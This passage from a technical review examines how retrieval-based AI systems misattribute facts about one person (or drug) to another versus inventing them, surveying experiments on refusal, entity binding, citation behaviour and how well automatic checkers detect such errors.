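One argument for a single category is that both errors affect people in the same way. If an answer wrongly says that Ana Ruiz has a conviction, she is no better off if it is Stein's than if it was invented, and the reader believes the same falsehood either way. Outsiders don't have the logs needed to tell the errors apart, and even with logs the origin can remain uncertain. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their own types often occur together. One category is enough for a headline figure on how often a system makes false claims about people.

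The distinction between misattribution and fabrication matters to anyone trying to fix the system, because a remedy for one error can produce the other. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a program that found invented names in summaries and replaced them with names from the source. Sometimes it chose the wrong name, or the source contained no right one, and the summary then gave a real person a false role. This is surely worse than naming an invented person, but a test that checked only whether each name appeared in the source would have counted it as an improvement.

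The causes also differ. Better documents or permission to abstain can help a model that invents claims because the search found nothing useful, but they don't help one that misreads the right document, as Westlaw's tool often did. To catch a misattribution, an evaluator needs to check whether the passage and the claim are about the same person.

The Volokh Conspiracy similarly divides libel suits into those over invention, merging and mischaracterisation. The blog counts Grybniak's suits, which belong to the last group, as the eighth and ninth over AI output in US courts. It describes them as different "at least in degree" from the earlier ones, because people often sue newspapers for overstating what a document alleges. In such a case a court can compare the answer with the source document, which doesn't exist for an invention.

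The distinction is therefore reliable enough to be useful, provided that evaluators treat overstatement separately and state which definition they are using. If they have a log of the passages, they can easily apply the output definition to every error, as long as they mark vague claims that could match by chance as doubtful. The removal test is worth the effort for serious or recurring errors. Without a log, as in Bernklau's case, the accurate label is "false claim of unknown origin".

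## When a system misattributes and when it invents

The search results limit which error a model can make, but they don't determine whether it makes one. Suppose a user asks whether Ana Ruiz has a criminal record, and no document says she does. If the retrieved passages describe Paul Stein's conviction, the model can attribute it to Ruiz, which is misattribution. If they describe no conviction, any conviction in the answer is a fabrication. In either case, the model can avoid the error by writing that it found no record.

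### Evidence about the wrong drug

The most direct experiment on this concerns drugs. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied systems that answer clinical questions from retrieved documents. By "deceptive grounding" they mean presenting evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question, which is the same kind of misattribution as presenting facts about one person as facts about another. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document, so the answer can pass automatic checks for invented content, faithfulness to the documents and real citations.

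Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the hardest conditions, the error rate ranged from 8 to 87 percent, depending on the model. Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached 86.7 percent, and the researchers conclude that specialising a model makes the problem worse. These conditions were designed to provoke the error, so the results are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use.

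The researchers then removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. Wrong-drug errors disappeared, and all the failures were now inventions. Part of this result is close to true by definition, because a model can't misapply evidence it doesn't have. The continued failures are more informative, because the models that failed could have said they lacked evidence but made something up instead. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger produces both errors.

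If the same holds for people, a developer who filters out documents about the wrong person may only turn misattributions into fabrications. That could still be an improvement, since fabrications are easier to catch.

Caruzzo and colleagues found a wrong-drug error rate of 7.8 percent across 740 drug-disease pairs in a deployed system. The rate was 13.6 percent for recently approved drugs, probably because less has been written about them, so the search returns more documents about older drugs.

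The researchers also tested an entity check, which flags answers whose cited evidence does not apply to the drug in the question. By human judgment, 97.0 percent of the answers it flagged contained this error (its precision), and it caught 98.7 percent of the answers that contained it (its recall).

The check's precision would probably be lower in a system that makes fewer errors. Suppose its precision is 97.0 percent when 7.8 percent of answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, it catches 77 of the 78 errors and wrongly flags two or three correct answers. If only 1 percent of answers are wrong, it catches about ten errors but still wrongly flags two or three correct ones, so its precision falls to about 79 percent.

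In July 2026 Caruzzo and colleagues wrote that no existing evaluation framework included such a check. Their claim may be out of date, because *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) appeared in September.

### What carries over to people

The basic weakness doesn't depend on the subject. A check that tests only whether content appears in a document will pass an answer that attributes Stein's conviction to Ruiz, just as it will pass an answer that attributes one drug's trial results to another.

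The percentages don't carry over to people, and they could differ in either direction. Two drugs of the same type often have similar effects, so applying one drug's results to the other is a poor inference but not an absurd one, whereas one person's conviction is no evidence about another person. But regulators try to keep drug names distinct, while nobody prevents two women from being called Ana Ruiz.

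The entity check would also need changes to work for people. A check that compares names could distinguish two drugs but not two people with the same name. It could also miss role errors if it tests only whether the passage is about the right person, so it has to determine whose conviction the passage describes.

People who have just entered the news or who appear in only a few documents are plausibly comparable to recently approved drugs, particularly since training also gives models less information about such people. The comparison is conjecture until somebody measures it.

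### When models refuse to answer

Both errors become less likely if a model refuses when its documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, examined how often models do this. It defines a context (the documents in the model's input) as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, and the evaluator doesn't have to know it in advance.

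This definition does not consider which person the question is about. Joren and colleagues give the example of the question "What sport does Mia play?", with documents about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count the context as sufficient because it answers the question whichever Mia the user means. By the same reasoning, passages 1 and 2 are sufficient for the question of what Ana Ruiz does for a living, yet they can lead a model to merge the two women. Joren and colleagues also mention the case in which the expected answer is about one person and the context describes a namesake. The context can then be sufficient even though it is about the wrong person.

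Joren and colleagues used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each question's context was sufficient to answer it. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used this method to sort questions from three general question sets. When the context was insufficient, leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this mostly to knowledge from training, though some questions were also easy to guess because they offered only two options. But the models also gave many wrong answers when they should have refused.

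Models refused less often once they had documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Two newer papers found the opposite. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, compared models with and without five retrieved abstracts.

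| Source | Models | Refusals without documents | Refusals with documents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Joren and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Joren and colleagues | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Joren and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Average of 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| *MuninAI* | Qwen3.6 | 22.6% | 74.9% |
| *MuninAI* | Qwen3.8 | 4.0% | 49.8% |

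The rows measure different things. Joren and colleagues used questions that have answers, so some refusals were lost because the documents let the model answer correctly. Thakur and colleagues report figures only for questions that the models should have refused. They built 300 of these from features added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, and gave the models only wiki pages from before that date. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper.

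Thakur and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it stated that the model lacked the information. Gemma 4 31B's answer did. Qwen3 32B's answer stated that copper horse armour doesn't exist, and gave the value for golden armour in case the user had meant that. An answer about a person could go wrong in the same way. A search that finds nothing supports the claim that "the documents don't mention a criminal record", but not the claim that "Ana Ruiz has no criminal record".

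In *MuninAI*, the extra refusals did more harm than good. When the search missed the relevant document, the Qwen models treated the retrieved abstracts as authoritative and did not draw on information from their training. They scored about 18 to 21 points lower with retrieved documents than without them.

Instructions also affect whether a model guesses. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them. The model refused to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly without any passages. A strict instruction can therefore stop a model from guessing, at least on easy questions about well-known subjects, but it can also stop the model from giving correct answers. It is less clear that such an instruction would stop a model from attributing one person's details to another, because a passage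 about the wrong person appears to contain the answer.

Training a model to refuse involves a similar trade-off. Thakur and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that other researchers had trained to abstain. Correct refusals rose from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the trained version attempted only 43.6 percent of the questions that did have answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined their sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent.

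Newer models still seem to have this problem. Across the 27 models, neither release date nor size was significantly associated with correct refusals, although larger models answered more questions correctly. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that many models gave plausible but ungrounded answers when the evidence was insufficient, while some refused questions they had enough information to answer.

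Invented answers may also follow stereotypes. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, describes a test in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical questions without the accompanying images. In 18 percent of cases, they invented a diagnosis using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group. The test involved no search, but it suggests that a model with no evidence about a person may invent details it associates with similar people.

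### A document about somebody else

A model can borrow a fact only if the search returns a document about the wrong subject and the model misuses it. Searches often return such documents. In the Minecraft test, each question came after a short description of what the player was doing. For 71.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages the description was based on, which was on topic but didn't contain the answer. When Thakur and colleagues removed the descriptions, all ten models they tested correctly refused more often.

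Questions about people often include background details, which can match reports about someone else. If a user asks whether "the detective in the Stein fraud case" has a conviction, several words in the question match reports of Stein's conviction.

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how often models misuse a true document. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and, for each question, wrote a closely related one with a different answer. They then added true documents answering the related question to the search results for the original. In their example, the user asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, and the added document names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake.

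Three search agents, models that run several searches before answering, each tried all the questions three times with the added documents and three times without. They gave the answer to the wrong question in 5 to 36 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The added documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch, from 69.3 to 52.0 percent on one benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same benchmark.

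Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs for each of two agents, Tongyi and Gemini. Excerpts of the added documents appeared in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose by nine points, and in at least one case the agent used the related answer as a clue. Documents about a neighbouring subject aren't necessarily harmful, so removing them all could cause a system to miss some correct answers.

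Zhang and colleagues also tried instructing the model to keep the original question fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With GPT-5 mini, the rate of wrong adoptions fell from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. A system that answers questions about people could easily add this instruction, though it left more than two thirds of the errors.

These results make it more likely that the wrong-drug errors reflect a general tendency rather than one specific to medicine. But the researchers planted the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search returns such material. Also, most of the questions weren't about confusing two people.

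Searching again can make borrowing more likely. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search when they judged the passages insufficient. Correct refusals fell from 56.4 to 46.4 percent on average, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first said it had no information about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The comparison can't separate the effect of new searches from that of having more text, but either would affect a system that keeps searching for information about an obscure person.

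### Passages separated from their names

Splitting documents into passages could cause misattribution even when the search finds the right document. Suppose an article names the bookkeeper Olga Brandt in one paragraph and continues "She admitted taking the money" in the next. If the split falls between the paragraphs, the second passage does not include Brandt's name. A model that receives it alongside a passage about Ana Ruiz might attribute the admission to Ruiz.

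Adding the title to each passage, as Wallat and colleagues did, could even make this worse. If the article's title is "Detective Ana Ruiz on her hardest cases", the only woman's name in the passage is now the wrong one.

Overlap between passages only partly helps. With OpenAI's default overlap of 400 tokens, a sentence that comes 50 tokens into one passage also comes 450 tokens into the previous one, which probably includes the name. But the search may still return only the passage without the name.

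This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture. Thakur and colleagues compared six search methods, but all of them used passages of about 1,500 characters, so the comparison can't show how cutting the documents differently affects the answers. A direct test would keep the documents, questions and model the same, cut the documents in several ways, and count how often the answers name the wrong person. Each version would also have to retrieve the same sentences, because otherwise a change in the error rate might come from the search finding different material.

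### Facts attached to the wrong name

Even when a passage is complete and includes every name, the model still has to match facts to people, which researchers call binding. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to bind Ann to pie to answer a question about what Ann loves.

Earlier research suggested that models match names to facts by position. To answer who loves pie, the model would locate "pie" in the second clause and retrieve the name from that clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position becomes unreliable in longer lists and that models combine it with two other signals. The lexical signal uses the word in the question to find the word paired with it, and the reflexive signal points directly to the answer word.

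To separate the signals, they gave a model two texts and copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other. The main text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the second text, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. After the copying, each signal favoured a different answer to the question about Tim:

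- The positional signal pointed to the second clause, so it favoured "jam".
- The lexical signal pointed to Ann, so it favoured "ale".
- The reflexive signal pointed to the word "pie".

The answers that the model then gave showed which signal was strongest. In lists of 20 clauses, position dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula for the score that the model gives to the answer in clause i:

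score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = l] + w₃ × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the strengths of those signals. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one clause. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width, σ, grows towards the middle of the list, so the positional signal also favours the neighbours of the correct clause. The formula's predictions matched those of a small Gemma model with a score of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the positional signal alone scored about 0.44.

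If models read court reports in the same way, they are most likely to attach a fact about one person to somebody mentioned nearby, and to do so most often in the middle of a long input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they added up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the clauses, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became less precise. But the clauses were still simple sentences with a name in each, without pronouns or people quoting one another. The copying also deliberately made the signals conflict, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same answer. The experiment therefore identifies a weak point but doesn't measure how often models make mistakes there.

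In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured mistakes by giving 16 models eight noun-action pairs, followed by 64 random tokens, and asking which action belonged to one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11 percent for the smallest model to 98 percent for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the right action. When the models answered wrongly, the probe found the right answer about 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice among the eight actions. So in some cases the model had the right pairing in its internal activity but gave the wrong one. Pushing that activity towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by 17 points on average across eight models, but by less than one point for the largest.

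A wrong name in an answer thus doesn't prove that the model failed to work out who did what. Disagreement between a probe and an answer could serve as a warning sign. It detected errors better than the models' own confidence did, but not clearly better than a simpler measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The largest model's near-perfect score suggests that current systems, which are generally much larger, would rarely fail at a task this simple, so their errors probably come from harder texts.

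### Citations that follow names

A citation makes a misattributed claim look more convincing, and van Dort and Heuss offer a reason a model might add one. They studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, cites a document. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it.

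They then applied activation patching, the technique of copying internal activity from one run into another. They copied the activity at particular layers and words, and separately the output of two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. After each change, they measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop. The effect of a patch that copies from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is

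score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

One of the most influential places was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activity at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the name as one it has already seen in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether to cite. The point at which the model produced the answer was not among the most influential. The citation may therefore come from a process that runs alongside the answer and doesn't depend on where the answer came from.

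Many components contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the citing behaviour, but no single head could restore much of it. Strengthening the group of components by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening another group removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, a similar boost raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 percent to only 2.4 percent.

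The evidence for name matching is less conclusive than it may seem. The relevant document contained both the name and the answer, while the irrelevant one was a randomly chosen sentence about something else, so a model would make the same choice whether it matched names or recognised useful evidence. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital and, for questions about people, a document about a namesake. If the model cited those as readily as the relevant document, the case for name matching would be much stronger.

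Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and that patching locates components but doesn't trace how information flows between them. They also didn't map how the model produces its answers. Their results could explain why a false claim about Detective Ruiz carries a citation to a page that names her, but not why the model made the claim.

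## How well automatic checkers notice the wrong person

If an answer cites passage 1 for the false claim that a court convicted Detective Ruiz, the checker has to work out that the conviction in the passage is someone else's, even though the passage also names her. Tests since 2019 show that many checkers handle such errors poorly, but most of those tests used small or outdated models. Recent tests of strong language models don't report errors about people separately, so it is unclear how often the best current checkers miss such errors.

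### How a checker scores a claim

An entailment model reads a passage and a claim and assigns a probability to each of three labels: the passage entails the claim, the passage contradicts it, or it does neither ("neutral"). The probabilities add up to 1. An evaluator can use the entailment probability as a score, or count a claim as supported when that probability is above a cut-off such as 0.5. Using a cut-off gives the 1 or 0 in the formulas for citation recall and precision.

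The right label for the claim about Ruiz's conviction is "neutral", because passage 1 neither establishes nor contradicts it. A checker that flags only contradictions would accept the claim even if it labeled it correctly.

A prompted language model follows written instructions instead. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) told models to flag an answer if at least one substantive claim contradicts the supplied text or can't reasonably be inferred from it. The model returns a verdict with a probability. In other set-ups, such as *HalluScan* (2026), the model first splits the answer into claims, and the score is the share of claims that are supported, as in FActScore.

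The instruction from Liu and colleagues covers role errors, since nobody can infer Ruiz's conviction from passage 1. But it doesn't mention people or tell the model to compare the person in the passage with the person in the claim.

Here are the passage and the false claim again:

> **Passage 1.** Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein, whom a court convicted of fraud in 2019.
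>
> **Claim.** A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019.

The claim keeps the phrases "a court convicted" and "of fraud in 2019" in their original order, and the name between them also comes from the passage. Only the passage's grammar shows that the claim is wrong, because "whom" refers to Stein and not to the person named in the claim. A checker that relies on shared words and phrases will tend to accept the claim.

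### Early tests with reused words

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes entailment models' reliance on shared words. In one kind of pair, the premise is that an actor paid a doctor, and the hypothesis is that the doctor paid the actor. The models they tested often wrongly classified such hypotheses as following from the premise. In the usual training data, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words nearly always does follow from it, so a model can do well in training without learning who did what to whom.

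PAWS, another test from 2019, measures how well models can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Many of its pairs have almost the same words in a different order, such as a flight from New York to Florida and one from Florida to New York. Models trained on older collections of paraphrases did badly but improved greatly after training on examples from PAWS, so the weakness came at least partly from the training data. Both tests help explain why a role error is hard to catch, but their results come from 2019 models and can't show how often current checkers fail.

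### Swapped and invented details in news summaries

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of error more systematically. Paid annotators edited summaries of news articles, making the smallest change that would introduce a single error. This produced 889 pairs, each with an original summary and a false version. The researchers specified the type of error for 693 pairs, and the annotators chose it for the other 196.

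For three types of error, the researchers kept Maynez and colleagues' distinction between intrinsic errors (built from the article) and extrinsic ones (added from outside):

- An entity error changes the subject or object of an event.
- A predicate error changes what happened.
- A circumstance error changes the time, duration or place.

A fourth type is the coreference error, in which a pronoun or other reference has a wrong or missing antecedent. The researchers didn't divide this type into intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

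Intrinsic entity errors are closest to role errors, but many of them don't involve people. In one example, the article values a drug shipment at more than $105 million and elsewhere mentions a seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The annotator changed the value to $250 million, and the researchers classified this as an intrinsic entity error.

Ma and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics using two measures, consistency and ROC AUC. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the false summary lower than the original. ROC AUC, the measure used for MontageLie, also compares summaries of different articles, and guessing scores 50 percent on it.

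A metric can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose a checker gives the true claim about Stein's conviction 0.95 and the false one about Ruiz 0.90. It has ranked the pair correctly, but if it gives true claims from other articles 0.85, no cut-off will reject the false claim without also rejecting those. BARTScore, which scores a summary by its probability under a language model, was the most consistent metric on the pairs with specified errors, at 91.9 percent, but its AUC was only 60.1 percent.

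Across the 12 metrics, AUC ranged from about 50 to just over 70 percent. The table shows AUC by error type for five of them, again on the pairs with specified errors. QAFactEval and Q² compare answers based on the article with answers to the same questions based on the summary, and the other three use entailment.

| Metric | Entity, intrinsic | Entity, extrinsic | Predicate, intrinsic | Predicate, extrinsic | Coreference |
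|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QAFactEval | 77.7 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 58.2 |
| Q² | 71.7 | 73.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| DAE | 70.1 | 67.7 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| FactCC | 62.9 | 57.0 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| SummaC | 58.0 | 57.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 50.1 |

The researchers conclude that metrics consistently perform poorly on intrinsic errors. The consistency scores support this, since all 12 metrics did worse on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones when the error type was specified. The gap was one point for BARTScore and largest for the two metrics that count matching word sequences. BLEU ranked 76.2 percent of the extrinsic pairs correctly but only 51.5 percent of the intrinsic ones, and ROUGE-2 fell from 77.7 to 57.1 percent.

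The AUC figures support the conclusion less well. Nine of the 12 metrics did worse on intrinsic errors, but by at most 3.5 points, and DAE, BARTScore and FactCC did slightly better. For entity errors, all three entailment metrics in the table did better when the wrong detail came from the article. BUMP is therefore good evidence that simple word matching fails to detect swapped details, but much weaker evidence that they are harder for entailment models to detect than invented ones, because those models did poorly on both.

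When annotators chose the errors freely, QAFactEval's AUC was 65.3 percent for intrinsic entity errors and 74.5 percent for extrinsic ones. Q² also scored eight points lower on intrinsic errors. These results give some reason to expect a larger gap in practice, but they come from only 28 intrinsic and 62 extrinsic pairs.

QAFactEval was worse at detecting coreference errors than any other type of error. SummaC did no better than chance on them by AUC, and it gave the false summary a lower score in only 46.9 percent of the pairs. This matters for reports about people because they contain many pronouns.

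QAFactEval may lead on entity errors because it compares answers to questions. The answer to "Whom did a court convict of fraud?" is Stein in passage 1 but Ruiz in the false claim. Comparing the two answers reveals an error that counting shared words would miss.

The scores are low partly because each false summary in the test differs from a true one by only a few words. On a comparable set of machine-written summaries, most metrics had an AUC of 70 to 84 percent. BUMP predates the use of prompted language models as checkers and doesn't include any, so its scores don't apply to them.

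### Pronouns and the choice of premise

Developers also have to decide how much of a document a checker processes at once. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) report in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* that premises in widely used training sets average 16 to 80 tokens, while documents in one of their two test collections average more than 2,500. When an entailment model receives such a long document whole, it often scores even true sentences near zero.

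The INFUSE method builds a shorter premise for each sentence it checks. It ranks the document's sentences by how strongly they entail the sentence being checked and how strongly that sentence entails them. It then adds them to the premise one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the "neutral" probability stops falling. The entailment probability at that point is the score. Averaged over seven sets of summaries, INFUSE reached an AUC of 65.8 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for a model given the whole document.

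Human annotators had recorded the type of each error in three of those sets. INFUSE did fairly well on wrong subjects and objects, giving more of them a score near zero than the other methods did. All four methods that Zhang and colleagues compared gave coreference errors relatively high entailment scores, though there were few examples. The researchers also looked at false sentences that INFUSE had scored near 1. Most differed from the document only in a few words or in word order, much like the pairs in HANS.

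Selecting sentences could also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, as splitting documents can. If the premise contains only "She admitted taking the money", without the sentence that names Olga Brandt, the checker can't detect that "Ana Ruiz admitted taking the money" is wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Entailment scores and human judgment

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) casts doubt on small entailment models more generally. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment model then scored every sentence against the trial record. To validate the scores, an annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects, such as factual accuracy and the absence of unsupported claims.

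The average entailment probability was the best of three scores based on the model. Its rank correlation with the annotator's overall ratings was 0.304, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the summaries and 0 would mean unrelated ones. With only 51 outputs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53.

For unsupported claims, the correlation was −0.058, effectively zero. The annotator judged these claims the most serious problem in the summaries, with an average rating of 1.55 out of 3. An entailment model should be good at finding them, since a trial record doesn't entail a detail it doesn't contain. Williams suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal score as long as it doesn't contradict the record. Another likely reason is that the model scored nearly everything low, so it couldn't separate the bad sentences from the rest. Its average entailment probability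 was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on which system wrote the summary, although the annotator rated factual accuracy at 2.29 out of 3.

The study gives no detection rate for misattribution because none of its six aspects covers confusing one person or drug with another. It does show that small entailment models can also miss invented content.

### Text that conflicts with its source

RAGTruth is a collection of answers and summaries that six language models wrote from documents. Human annotators marked each passage that conflicts with the source, and each that is baseless, meaning the source doesn't support it. Researchers can therefore compare how well a checker detects the two kinds of error.

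Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, present a checker that uses a small model with 0.4 billion parameters. It hides a word of the answer, tries to recover it by finding a match in the source, and flags the word if it can't find a good match. It caught 76 to 83 percent of baseless text, depending on how obvious the error was, but only 16 to 18 percent of conflicting text. In a sample that one of the researchers checked by hand, it misjudged 12 of 71 baseless words and 32 of 41 conflicting ones.

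The method explains much of this. If the checker hides "Ruiz" in the claim "A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019", it will find "Ruiz" right after "Ana" in passage 1 and probably accept the word, even though Ruiz has a different role there. Any checker that treats a word as faithful because the source contains it will have the same weakness.

Still, the 16 to 18 percent detection rate is for all conflicting text, not just errors about people. Conflicting text includes wrong numbers, such as an answer that puts a law's threshold at twenty employees when the source gives a range of four to fifteen. And an annotator might well have marked the claim about Ruiz as baseless rather than conflicting, since passage 1 doesn't rule out a conviction for her.

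### Strong language models as checkers

Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a far stronger model, on RAGTruth in October 2026. It missed 6 percent of the responses that contained an error. It missed 9 percent of those with a single marked error and 22 percent of those with only subtle errors. It also wrongly flagged 29 percent of the clean responses.

At these rates, if 50 out of 1,000 answers contained an error, GPT-6 Sol would catch 47 of them but also flag 274 correct answers, so only about one in seven warnings would be right.

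Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators overlooked. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines a revised set of RAGTruth labels that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no error. The revision mostly adds overgeneralisations, numerical or logical slips, and inferences stated as fact. Its named categories don't include confusing one person with another.

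Liu and colleagues separate contradicted from invented facts on two tests, HADTest and FAVABench, but don't separate conflicting from baseless text on RAGTruth. HADTest contains responses into which GPT-4o inserted one factual error. FAVABench contains ordinary responses from ChatGPT and Llama in which human annotators marked the errors. The table compares GPT-6 Sol with a Perplexity model that returns only a verdict and a probability and costs about 0.5 to 1 percent as much. "Missed" is the share of faulty responses that the checker passed, and "false alarms" is the share of clean ones that it flagged.

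| Test | Type of error | GPT-6 Sol: missed | GPT-6 Sol: false alarms | Perplexity: missed | Perplexity: false alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RAGTruth | Conflicting or baseless | 6% | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| HADTest | Contradicted fact | 28% | 12% | 41% | 6% |
| HADTest | Invented fact | 8% | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| FAVABench | Contradicted fact | 17% | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| FAVABench | Invented or exaggerated | 41% | 22% | 56% | 16% |

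On HADTest, GPT-6 Sol missed contradicted facts more than three times as often as invented ones. The contradicted facts include the "factual inference errors" in Xu and colleagues' scheme, some of which confuse one person with another, so this result would fit misattributions being harder to catch. But on FAVABench, GPT-6 Sol missed far more of the invented or exaggerated facts than of the contradicted ones, partly because it flagged fewer responses when looking for them. When misses and false alarms count equally, the six models tested show no consistent gap between the two kinds of error on FAVABench.

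In both comparisons, the models received no source passage and had to check the facts against what they had learned in training. That training may be enough to establish that a famous politician has no criminal conviction, but it can't be enough for an obscure detective. The results on HADTest and FAVABench therefore measure factual recall more than the ability to compare a claim with a passage.

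Huang and Lane (2026) did give their checkers a source in *SHAM-Bench*, a test of 6,461 examples drawn from six existing collections, including RAGTruth and FAVABench. A prompted GPT-5 mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 errors that human annotators had marked. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 missed errors. It attributed 64 percent to mistakes by the human annotators, 14 percent to overgeneralisation, 11 percent to unsupported details and 7 percent to "misattribution".

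The category is broader than misattribution as this report uses the term. It includes facts about one entity applied to another and details merged from separate cases, but also claims that cite the wrong source passage. The 7 percent figure is a share of the errors that GPT-5 mini missed, or about 177 cases. Those cases would be about 89 percent of all such errors if the test contained 200 of them, but only about 9 percent if it contained 2,000. Nobody categorized the errors that GPT-5 mini caught, so its detection rate for this category is unknown.

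The test also includes 152 biographies, the closest material to answers about people. GPT-5 mini identified faulty sentences in these better than any of the trained checkers, with an F1 score of 0.784. Huang and Lane don't break down this result by type of error either.

Their other results suggest that checkers are more reliable when they reason before answering. Reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 for locating the exact faulty words from 0.425 to 0.498, and a small Qwen model's from 0.298 to 0.442. It could help with role errors, since a model that first writes down whom the court convicted is less likely to accept the wrong name. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from catching more of these errors.

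Trained checkers, by contrast, often did well only on text like their training data. A Llama model trained on RAGTruth scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions but 0.327 on FAVABench. FAVA, a checker trained on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, scored 0.761 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.235 on FAVABench, which came from the same research project as FAVA. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a checker will notice a kind of error that is rare in its training data.

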